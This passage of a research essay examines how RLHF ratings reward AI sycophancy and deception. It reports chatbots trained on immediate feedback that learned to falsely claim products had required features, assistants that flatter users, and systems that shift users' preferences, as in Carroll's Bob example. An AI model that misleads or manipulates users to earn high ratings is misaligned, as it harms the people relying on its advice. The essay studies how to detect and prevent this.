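An invented example shows how this removes the reward for raising false hopes. A store doesn't list the resolution of its cheapest television, which has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and leaving without a television is worth 0. If the store's chatbot assures her that it is 8K, she becomes 95% sure and buys it. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she leaves.

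| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the television has 8K | Buys | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| Admits it doesn't know | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

Immediate ratings favour the false claim. A more emphatic claim that made her completely certain would raise the foresight value to 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.40. Under hindsight ratings, the chatbot therefore gains nothing by making her more hopeful than she needs to be to buy.

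Liang and colleagues stress that this holds even if the world model is wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. That is true of the incentive to distort her expectations, but the errors can still bias the ratings. If the world model estimated the chance of 8K at 60%, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.20 and score higher than the honest answer. Training would then teach the chatbot to steer customers towards whatever the world model overrates. The false claim would also score higher if the chance really were 60%, because hindsight value rewards advice that leads to good decisions, whether or not the advice is true.

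### The simulated shop

Liang's team tested the method mainly on a shopping chatbot. Each scenario offers three products of one kind, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the features, some of which are marked as unspecified, but the customer does not. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

The chatbots were two small Llama models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, made their decisions, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, in which a customer visited two stores and chose the one with the better service. They used 10,000 of these for training and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

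The study measured true utility by what the customer ended up with. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $600 and the customer pays $800 for a suitable one, her utility is 0.75. An unsuitable purchase scores −1, and no purchase scores 0.

Some chatbots learned from immediate feedback. Others learned from partial hindsight, in which the customer finds out whether the product she bought meets her requirement before giving feedback. A third group learned from oracle hindsight, which gives her full information. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, including the oracle figures from an earlier version of *RLHS* (2025). Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on the comparisons, while PPO trains it against a reward model fitted to them.

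| Feedback in training | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, satisfaction reached the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, an average score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The rating instructions listed misleading or incorrect information under the lowest mark, but the simulated customers could not detect it.

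Hindsight made the average utility positive but modest. In some scenarios no product is suitable, so even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the result for immediate feedback.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate feedback had changed the chatbot's claims. When the product information left a feature unspecified, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the feature was listed as missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the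 link between its beliefs and its claims, rather than confusing it about the products.

The team repeated the main experiment with restaurant recommendations, where a diner might require a gluten-free menu, and with advice on online courses. They used Llama-3-8B and the same amount of data for each. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback substantially improved utility.

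Some of the benefit carried over to general tests, even though the models had trained only on shopping. On one set of tests for invented information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. Its sycophancy, measured by how far its answers shifted with users' stated preferences, fell only slightly with hindsight, from 0.685 to 0.667.

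### Two hundred human shoppers

The team then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants needed a product that met a particular requirement. They could ask about the relevant feature and the price, and they read replies the researchers had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

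| Feedback in training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

These participants were fresh raters, because each took part only once. Their immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots and slightly favoured the worse one. A paid rater reading the same conversation would have known no more about the products. The study is therefore direct evidence that using fresh raters doesn't protect against misleading answers, and that showing raters one more fact about the outcome can.

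The experiment is weaker evidence about how often such chatbots mislead. The earlier version of *RLHS* reports that the first chatbot gave false information in 80% of cases and the second in none, but although there were many participants, there were only ten scenarios, too few to estimate either rate precisely. The participants also had an assigned requirement and no money at stake.

Nearly all the ratings used in training came from a language model, so the results depend on how closely its judgments match people's. The researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios and compared the majority's choice of store with the model's. The choices matched in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a model that agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios would have about a one in twenty chance of matching on all ten. Real shoppers may also be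 harder to please. Their average score of 3.74 is well below the near-perfect scores that simulated customers gave Llama-2-7B, although the difference between the two chatbots could explain part of the gap.

### What the buyer never finds out

Seeing the outcome helps raters correct only for what the outcome reveals. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight told him that the $950 model was the only one that met his requirement, and he bought it. His utility was 0.81, but he could not have learned from the outcome that he had overpaid. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them.

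Partial hindsight also can't expose a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases, because customers who bought nothing learned nothing more. Oracle hindsight would reveal both faults, but outside a simulation few people see the results of choices they didn't make. For example, a café owner who signs a lease finds out how that site does but doesn't learn how the one across the road would have done.

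The rater also still reads the conversation, so a warm or confident manner from the AI can influence the rating, even though only the outcome counts in the formula. This leaves some room for flattery, especially when the outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Showing the rater the conversation also has an advantage, because bad means can produce good outcomes. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their loan experiment that approval should not depend on results. Hindsight simulation keeps the advice out of the world model's prediction, but the user's decision still depends on the advice. If a chatbot frightened customers into buying suitable televisions, the outcomes would be good, and only a rater who read the conversation could object. Hindsight is therefore most useful where the main danger is a false expectation and the outcome is a fair test of the advice.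 In those cases, it can change how the rater ranks the conversations that remain after harmful ones are removed, whereas an outside judge who only filters out harmful conversations cannot.

### Simulating longer consequences

In the shop, the outcome is a single fact about a product. Most advice has consequences that take longer to emerge, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the simulation covers N steps and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the unseen future can change a comparison between two assistants by at most

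γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. Long simulations can therefore come close to the full value of the advice, provided that each step is accurate.

Accuracy is harder to achieve over many steps. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as world models for computer tasks and found that they predicted the next state well but got rapidly worse at predicting whole procedures. Simulating people is also difficult. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) notes that simulations of customers still struggle with long-term adaptation and with rare, serious failures, and recommends checking them continually against real records and human evaluation. Simulating a café's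 first three years requires predicting both long sequences of events and how people will behave. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need simulations adapted to each case.

The alternative is to wait for real outcomes. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

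This fits Liang and colleagues' account, but the evidence is slight. Of five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and its p-value of 0.045 would not be significant after correcting for five tests. An email also shows only that something relevant may have happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected the second ratings but did not train a model on them. A conference version of the hindsight work, *RLHS* (2026), appeared in July with the same three settings. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a version trained on real people's delayed ratings.

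Real outcomes can also be hard to interpret. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being had not improved at a follow-up two to three weeks later. The outcomes matter when so many people act on the advice, but someone whose life has barely changed can hardly tell from that which answer was at fault.

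Some people don't recognise a bad outcome. In roughly 50 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude supported. Most kept those beliefs, even as some lost money, damaged relationships or became isolated. A customer whose television lacks 8K can see the mistake on the box, but someone who confronts an imagined conspirator may take the denial as further proof. A hindsight rating from that person would not correct their first one, and a simulated outcome would help only if they believed it.

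### Changed tastes

Both formulas contain the same θ, the customer's tastes. Hindsight replaces her beliefs about the world with the world model's predictions, but she still judges the outcome by her own tastes. Liang and colleagues treat θ as a constant, so their proof and experiments don't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

Suppose months of conversation with the chatbot had persuaded the customer to want only an 8K television, when she would once have been happy with a cheaper 4K set. She buys an 8K model, finds that it is exactly as described, and gives the chatbot the top rating. Hindsight would not change her rating, because she had no false expectation to correct. A user who has come to value praise for its own sake would likewise rate a flattering assistant highly, however many accurate simulations they saw. Studies that return to the same people, such as PRISM-X,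 can measure how far tastes really shift over time.

Separate raters could help, since the assistant has not changed their tastes, and developers could show them simulated outcomes to guard against misleading answers. But these raters would judge the outcome by their own θ rather than the user's. Liang and colleagues observe that people differ in preferences, expertise and risk tolerance, so the same result can be worth more to one user than to another. In the shop example, the rater knew the customer's requirement because the researchers had written it down. A stranger shown that the café had survived its first year on thin profits would still need to know whether its owner thought that was worth the risk.

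## The same conversations rated by participants and by outsiders

The best argument against separate raters is that they know less than the user. She knows what she wanted, what she had already tried and how the exchange felt, while someone reading the transcript has to guess. Using separate raters avoids ratings that the assistant has influenced, but if they guess poorly, their ratings miss much of what ratings are supposed to measure.

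Researchers can test this by having both the participant and outsiders rate the same conversation. Their ratings often differ, but that alone doesn't show who is right.

### What the person who asked knows

Web search offers a fairly clean test because lists of links don't contain flattery. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had once typed into Google for their own purposes. For each query, they showed two lists of results side by side to the query's owner and to five other assessors. In five experiments, they had made one list worse on average, for example by moving lower-ranked results up.

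Owners favoured the better list more strongly in all five experiments, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. In the experiment most favourable to owners, it took 24 owners to establish which list was better, compared with 43 other people. In another, it took 60 people from either group. "Better" meant closer to Google's own ranking, which owners might have remembered. To rule out memory as the explanation, one experiment used two lists that both departed from the original ranking after the first result, and owners still did better.

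Outsiders also struggle to read feelings. In an experiment reported in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), social media users labelled the emotions in their own posts, and other people then labelled the same posts. The paper describes their agreement as low to fair, and somewhat better when the labeller resembled the poster demographically. No AI system had influenced the posters' labels, so a gap between insiders and outsiders can arise just because outsiders have less information.

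### Chatbot conversations read by strangers

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) provides the most direct comparison for chatbots. Svikhnushina and Pu started with 1,920 conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots designed for emotional topics. Each worker had played someone in an assigned happy or sad situation, then rated the chatbot on qualities such as politeness and empathy. Svikhnushina and Pu recruited new workers to read the conversations, three for each, and answer the same questions.

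The outsiders barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their ratings of individual conversations correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. Participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or sad, and the size of that effect differed between chatbots, but outsiders' ratings showed neither pattern.

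Noise explains part of the weak correlation. If three raters agree at a level of 0.11, their average has a reliability of about 0.27, so it can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than 0.52, the square root of 0.27. More raters would therefore have helped. Better raters would have helped too, since GPT-4 read the same conversations with detailed instructions and its ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.58. The transcripts evidently contained more about participants' opinions than the human readers picked up.

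Outsiders agreed with participants much more closely on the chatbots' average scores, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.61 and not statistically significant. One chatbot that scores far from the others can produce this combination, and the outsiders' ratings clearly separated only one from the rest. Outsiders may therefore be good enough to catch a bad release but not to rank similar ones. Training a reward model is more demanding still, because the model learns from judgments of individual answers.

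The participants were also acting, so they had no private need that the outsiders could have missed. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations closer to ordinary use. Its participants discussed a real emotional experience with a chatbot (GPT-4o or a large Llama model) or questioned it about an assigned topic. They rated how much they liked each conversation and how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the 314 conversations, with instructions to judge as if they were the user.

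| | Emotional experiences | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between participants and outsiders, liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between participants and outsiders, similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |

Participants who thought the chatbot wrote like them usually liked the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67. Outsiders could not see this similarity, or saw a different one. In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally but gradually became more casual in response to the chatbot's breezy style. She rated the similarity 2 out of 5, while the outsiders averaged 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that she remembered having to adjust, whereas the outsiders noticed how alike the two sounded by the end. If so, she noticed that the chatbot had influenced how she wrote, and the outsiders missed it.

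Asking outsiders to predict the user's opinion doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. The two in each pair agreed 47.4% of the time.

### How reliable outsiders are

Some qualities are easier to judge from a transcript than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 people and kept 1,053 annotations from the 117 who passed their checks. The annotations covered 200 conversations about films and scored each on 18 qualities.

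This study compares outsiders only with one another. It has no ratings from the participants, so it can't show whether the outsiders were right about them. The conversations were also between two humans, one of whom recommended films to the other.

To measure reliability, Müller and colleagues split the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between conversations (D), differences in how generous raters are (G), and everything else (E). If k people rate each conversation, the reliability of their average is

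D / (D + (G + E) / k).

A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in the average scores came from the conversations. Adding raters shrinks the other two parts but leaves D unchanged. The last column of the table gives the number of raters needed, by this formula, for a reliability of 0.75, the level above which the researchers call it good.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
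|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

InstructGPT usually had one rater per comparison. That can be enough for a reward model, which averages over many prompts, but one outsider's rating of the rapport in a particular conversation is mostly noise.

Reliability depends on how much the conversations differ. The figure for humanness may be low because every recommender was human, leaving the raters little variation to detect. Conversations with chatbots of varying quality could give higher figures.

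Raters' scores on the 18 qualities also largely reflected one overall impression, a pattern known as a halo effect. Raters who found a conversation satisfactory also tended to call the recommender trustworthy, accurate and easy to understand. Scores for rapport, humanness and a few other qualities were more distinct, but most of these were the qualities on which raters agreed least. Outsiders asked to score accuracy and satisfaction separately may therefore give both nearly the same score. This is a problem for Coyne's proposal to have raters judge different qualities separately, at least if the same people judge them all from a transcript. Participants might show a halo effect too, but Müller's team had no way to check.

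Outside raters can agree closely and still be wrong. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated user satisfaction in 150 conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks for simulated users. Their agreement was high, at 0.79, but the agents had failed at the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as the overall failure rate of 57.3%. Presumably all three raters had responded to the agents' pleasant manner.

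### When the participant has been swayed

So far, participants' ratings have been the standard, and outsiders have failed to match it. But the assistant may have swayed the participants, in which case outsiders should disagree with them.

Research on flattery between people supports this possibility. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews evidence that people who receive flattery tend to like the flatterer, partly because they want to believe the praise. Observers don't have that reason to believe it and more readily suspect a motive. In the paper's own experiments, observers often thought that a leader who did favours for a flatterer had naively fallen for the flattery. A conversation with an assistant usually has no observers, which is why *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls AI sycophancy a "private mirror". A separate rater would act as an observer.

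Outsiders have biases too, however. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016) describes experiments in which shoppers who watched a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense reacted negatively, partly out of envy. An outside rater might likewise mark down warmth that the user needed.

Two experiments from 2026 show how strongly users can favour agreeable assistants. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. An "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. The researchers first tested how often each persona gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. On ordinary questions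 without such pressure, all four scored about the same, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure rather than its knowledge.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. They gave the objective persona an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. It also scored lower than every other persona on respect. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable. In a separate study with 198 people, the persona that gave feedback on their emails made no detectable difference to the quality of the final drafts.

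These results don't establish that users prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, where the objective persona had no correct answer to defend. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. Some participants may have disliked being contradicted, and others may have found the persona brusque. Brusqueness is a real fault, and the participants were well placed to notice it.

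To control for tone, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave every assistant the same instructions about it. Each of 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

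People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The assistant made people feel understood by agreeing with whatever they believed, so a rating that rewards the feeling will also reward the agreement. But an outsider can't feel understood on someone else's behalf, and rapport was among the qualities that Müller's outsiders judged least reliably. Using separate raters therefore loses the most information about rapport, which is also where users' ratings do the most to encourage sycophancy.

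The choice doesn't show influence, since people may already have preferred affirmation. Better evidence comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one, even though the assistants remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Because assignment was random, influence is the likely explanation for that difference. However, the difference is in how people judged their friends and family, and the researchers did not test whether people also judged other assistants' answers differently.

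The rise in feeling understood may also have an innocent explanation. Participants may have become better at explaining themselves, which would have improved the later conversations. Outsiders could help settle this by rating early and late transcripts in random order. If the late ones looked no better, the change would more probably be in the participants than in the conversations. Based on Müller's figures, each transcript would probably need around 20 raters.

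### Telling lost information from influence

Lost information and influence predict different results if researchers change what outsiders know, when participants rate or how the assistant behaves.

| Test | If outsiders lack information | If the assistant swayed participants |
|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders the user's goal, written down before the conversation | The gap narrows | The gap remains |
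| Ask participants again later, before they learn the outcome | Their ratings hold steady | Their ratings move towards the outsiders' |
| Randomly vary how much the assistant flatters | The gap stays about the same | The gap widens with flattery |

For the first test, the user has to state her goal beforehand, because an assistant that sways her could also change what she says she wanted. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues tried something similar in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024). Many questions put to language models omit details a rater would need, such as whether someone asking about coffee has high blood pressure. The researchers had models invent plausible details and gave them to some raters but not others.

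When only the raters received the extra context, agreement among three human raters rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and their preferred model stayed the same in all three comparisons. When the models had the context too, human raters changed their preference in one comparison, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o. Raters given context also relied somewhat less on style to explain their choices. These results suggest that a short description of the user helps outsiders only modestly. But Malaviya and colleagues used invented details, and there was no real user whose opinion the raters could have matched.

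More complete information may help more. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a simulated user who knew its full need separated successful from failed results better than outside raters did. In *GAUGE*, language-model judges that considered the task's rules also distinguished success from failure better than the satisfaction ratings did. Only 20.0% of the conversations they accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that test. So outsiders who know what counts as success can recover some of what the user knows without having been influenced by the assistant.

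The second test should separate the effect of time from the effect of new facts. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, the email that prompted a second rating sometimes also showed that the chatbot had been wrong. To avoid this, people could reread their own transcripts after a few days, before the advice had had any consequences. A fall in their ratings would suggest that their initial enthusiasm had faded. But ratings could also fall because people had forgotten why an answer was useful, so the researchers would need a comparison group that had talked to a neutral assistant.

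The third test looks at the direction of the errors. Ignorance should make outsiders err in both directions, whereas flattery should push participants in one. Numaya's averages show no clear sign of a general push. In the emotional conversations, participants' liking ratings averaged 3.47 and outsiders' 3.50. On assigned topics, participants gave higher ratings than outsiders (3.96 compared with 3.56), but the outsiders' sample included more of the conversations participants disliked. However, none of those chatbots had instructions to flatter. Ibrahim's and Naveed's experiments did vary the amount of sycophancy, and both teams could run the test by having outsiders rate their transcripts.

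Suppose, as an invented example, that café owners rate a flattering assistant 1.0 point above a candid one right after talking to both, and 0.6 above it a week later. Outsiders who know the owners' goals rate the flattering assistant 0.1 below the candid one, and outsiders who don't know the goals rate it 0.5 below. The owners' first ratings and the uninformed outsiders' ratings differ by 1.5 points. Telling outsiders the goals removes 0.4 of that gap, which was due to missing information. Waiting a week removes another 0.4, which was probably due to influence that faded. The remaining 0.7 could reflect how the conversation felt, a lasting change in the owners' standards, or the outsiders' distaste for flattery.

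Researchers could isolate the outsiders' distaste by asking each café owner to rate another owner's conversation as well as her own. The same people would then be both participants and outsiders, so differences between people couldn't explain a gap in the ratings. If an owner enjoyed praise of her own plan but saw through the same praise of someone else's, her place in the conversation would explain the gap. If months of flattery had changed what she thought good advice looked like, she would rate both conversations highly, and rereading her own a week later wouldn't change her mind. Detecting that change requires a record of how she judged answers before she began using the system.

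## PRISM-X: the same raters two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial record of this kind. In late 2023, Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and her colleagues recruited 1,500 people for the original dataset, PRISM. The participants talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each person also wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries returned for the follow-up. Most of the 530 were using AI more often than in 2023.

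### More use, the same stated wishes

| Share of the 530 returning participants | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves "very familiar" with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

Over the two years, 76.0% of participants began using AI more often and 4.0% less often. The 2.1% who said they had never used it are about 11 people, all of whom had talked to several models in the first study. Online research participants probably use AI more than most people, so a developer could find more non-users elsewhere. But a pool of raters who have never used AI is already hard to recruit, and its members would be unusual people.

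Kirk and colleagues showed each participant their own statement from 2023, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Participants could also edit the statement, and 46.8% did. The average edit changed 121 characters. The researchers call this small, but it is about the length of a short sentence, and the statements were two to five sentences long. When the researchers sorted the preferences into themes, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

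This is evidence that two years of heavier use did not overturn what people say they want from AI, but it is weak evidence about how they rate answers. Suppose the café owner wrote in 2023 that she wanted honest advice. She could endorse that statement just as strongly in 2025, even if she had come to believe that an honest assessment of her plans would praise them.

People also like to appear consistent, and few will disagree with their own earlier statement when a researcher shows it to them. It would be fairer to have participants write a new statement before seeing the old one. It would also help to know how many would agree with a stranger's statement. If 85% would agree with a stranger's request for accurate, polite and unbiased answers, then 92% agreement with their own is weak evidence that their wishes hadn't changed.

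### Change is not the same as influence

The study also has no comparison group of people who went without AI for those two years. The importance of this is clearest from the definition of influence that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let θ stand for a person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates a system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions. Each policy makes some paths of θ over time more likely than others, and a policy influences the person if

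P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T | π_noop),

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The comparison is between two possible histories of the same person, one with the system and one without it.

Comparing 2023 with 2025 therefore measures change, which can be larger or smaller than the assistant's influence. Suppose the café owner scored candid advice one point above flattery in both years. Two years of running a business might have taught her to value candour more, and without the assistant the gap might have grown to 1.5 points. The assistant would then have influenced her by half a point, even though her ratings did not change. If instead the gap had grown by exactly as much as experience alone would have produced, the assistant would have had no influence.

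Carroll and colleagues concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. Defining it is especially hard once most people use AI. Someone who gives up their AI assistant still reads menus, reviews and emails that other people wrote with AI. Researchers who compared users with abstainers would therefore learn what personal use does, but miss any change that reached both groups through the culture.

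### Ratings from 2023 already rewarded sycophancy

If current raters may have changed, a developer could go back to ratings from when people used AI less. Kirk and colleagues did something close to this when they trained one version of a small Llama model on all the PRISM ratings together, and another that also learned a separate profile for each rater. The returning participants then chatted with both versions, the original Llama model, and a version with personal details in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

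On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points above the original and the personalised version 5.78 points above it. So people's ratings from 2023 still predicted what they liked in 2025. In one respect this is better evidence of stable tastes than the 92.0%, because people were rating answers rather than stating wishes. But it is coarse evidence, because a lasting taste for longer and more specific answers would be enough to produce most of the result, even if people's attitude to flattery had shifted. The trained versions wrote longer answers, and the pooled version's advantage shrank sharply once the researchers adjusted for length.

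Training on the 2023 ratings also made the model more sycophantic. An AI grader scored its replies half a point higher for sycophancy on a 1-to-10 scale, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool). With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher in 2025. Multiplying that by the half-point increase suggests that sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points of the trained versions' average lead of 5 points. More specific answers account for about 2.2. These are correlations, so the split is only approximate.

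The 2023 ratings are therefore not a clean baseline. Four fifths of the returning participants had already used a language model by then, and earlier systems might have taught them to enjoy agreement. A simpler explanation is that they already enjoyed it, as people do when others agree with them. Either way, a developer who went back to the 2023 ratings would avoid any later influence but would still train a model that flatters users.

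### Bob and the conspiracy content

Another drawback of old ratings is that they can depend on the state the rater was in at the time. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original state if the system stops showing it. His rating of each action depends on which state he is in.

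| Action | Rating from Bob in his original state | Rating from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, so a developer has to decide which version's ratings to use. The totals below sum these ratings over three steps, starting with Bob in his original state.

| Whose ratings count | Leave him alone throughout | Show the content throughout |
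|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |

If Bob rates each action as it happens, the system loses 100 on the first step by converting him and gains 100 on every later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but from three steps onward converting him yields more. If only his final opinion counts, converting him yields more even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary RLHF as similar to this last case, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

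Only the ratings Bob would have given at the start protect him. A panel whose judgments a developer collects once and never updates works the same way, because the system can't change those judgments later. But this protection depends on when the developer collects them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the results in the table reverse, and the system's best policy is to keep showing him the content. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would try to convert him again, because it would still be using his earlier ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Collecting new ratings from time to time may not fix it, since if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same content.

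Lock-in can also preserve tastes that nobody corrupted. Carroll and colleagues give a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would want the system to respect Bob's original wishes but would at least hesitate over Diana's. Because the numbers are identical, a rule based only on ratings can't treat the two differently, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

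A permanent panel from 2023 would contain both kinds of people. It would protect everyone's earlier standards from later flattery, but it would also hold assistants to the wishes of people who had barely used one. It would miss the growing demand for personalised guidance. It also wouldn't stop a system from changing its users. In another of Carroll's examples, Derek longs to be a poet and an assistant helps him become one, but he hates the life.

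Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each one either permits influence that seems objectionable or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction, which protects Bob but also keeps the system from getting Diana off the couch.

### Unchanged models, harsher votes

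PRISM-X did not have people rate the same answers twice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closer, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Many of the models never changed, so the same pairs kept appearing for more than a year. The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes cast on such pairs between May 2023 and August 2024.

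They suppose that a voter sees quality q in each answer and has a minimum standard r. She votes "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r.

If a rater thinks two answers are worth 5 and 4 and her standard, r, is 3, she votes for the better one. If her standard rises to 6, she rejects both, although she still prefers the same one. Raising r therefore has the same effect as lowering every score by an equal amount.

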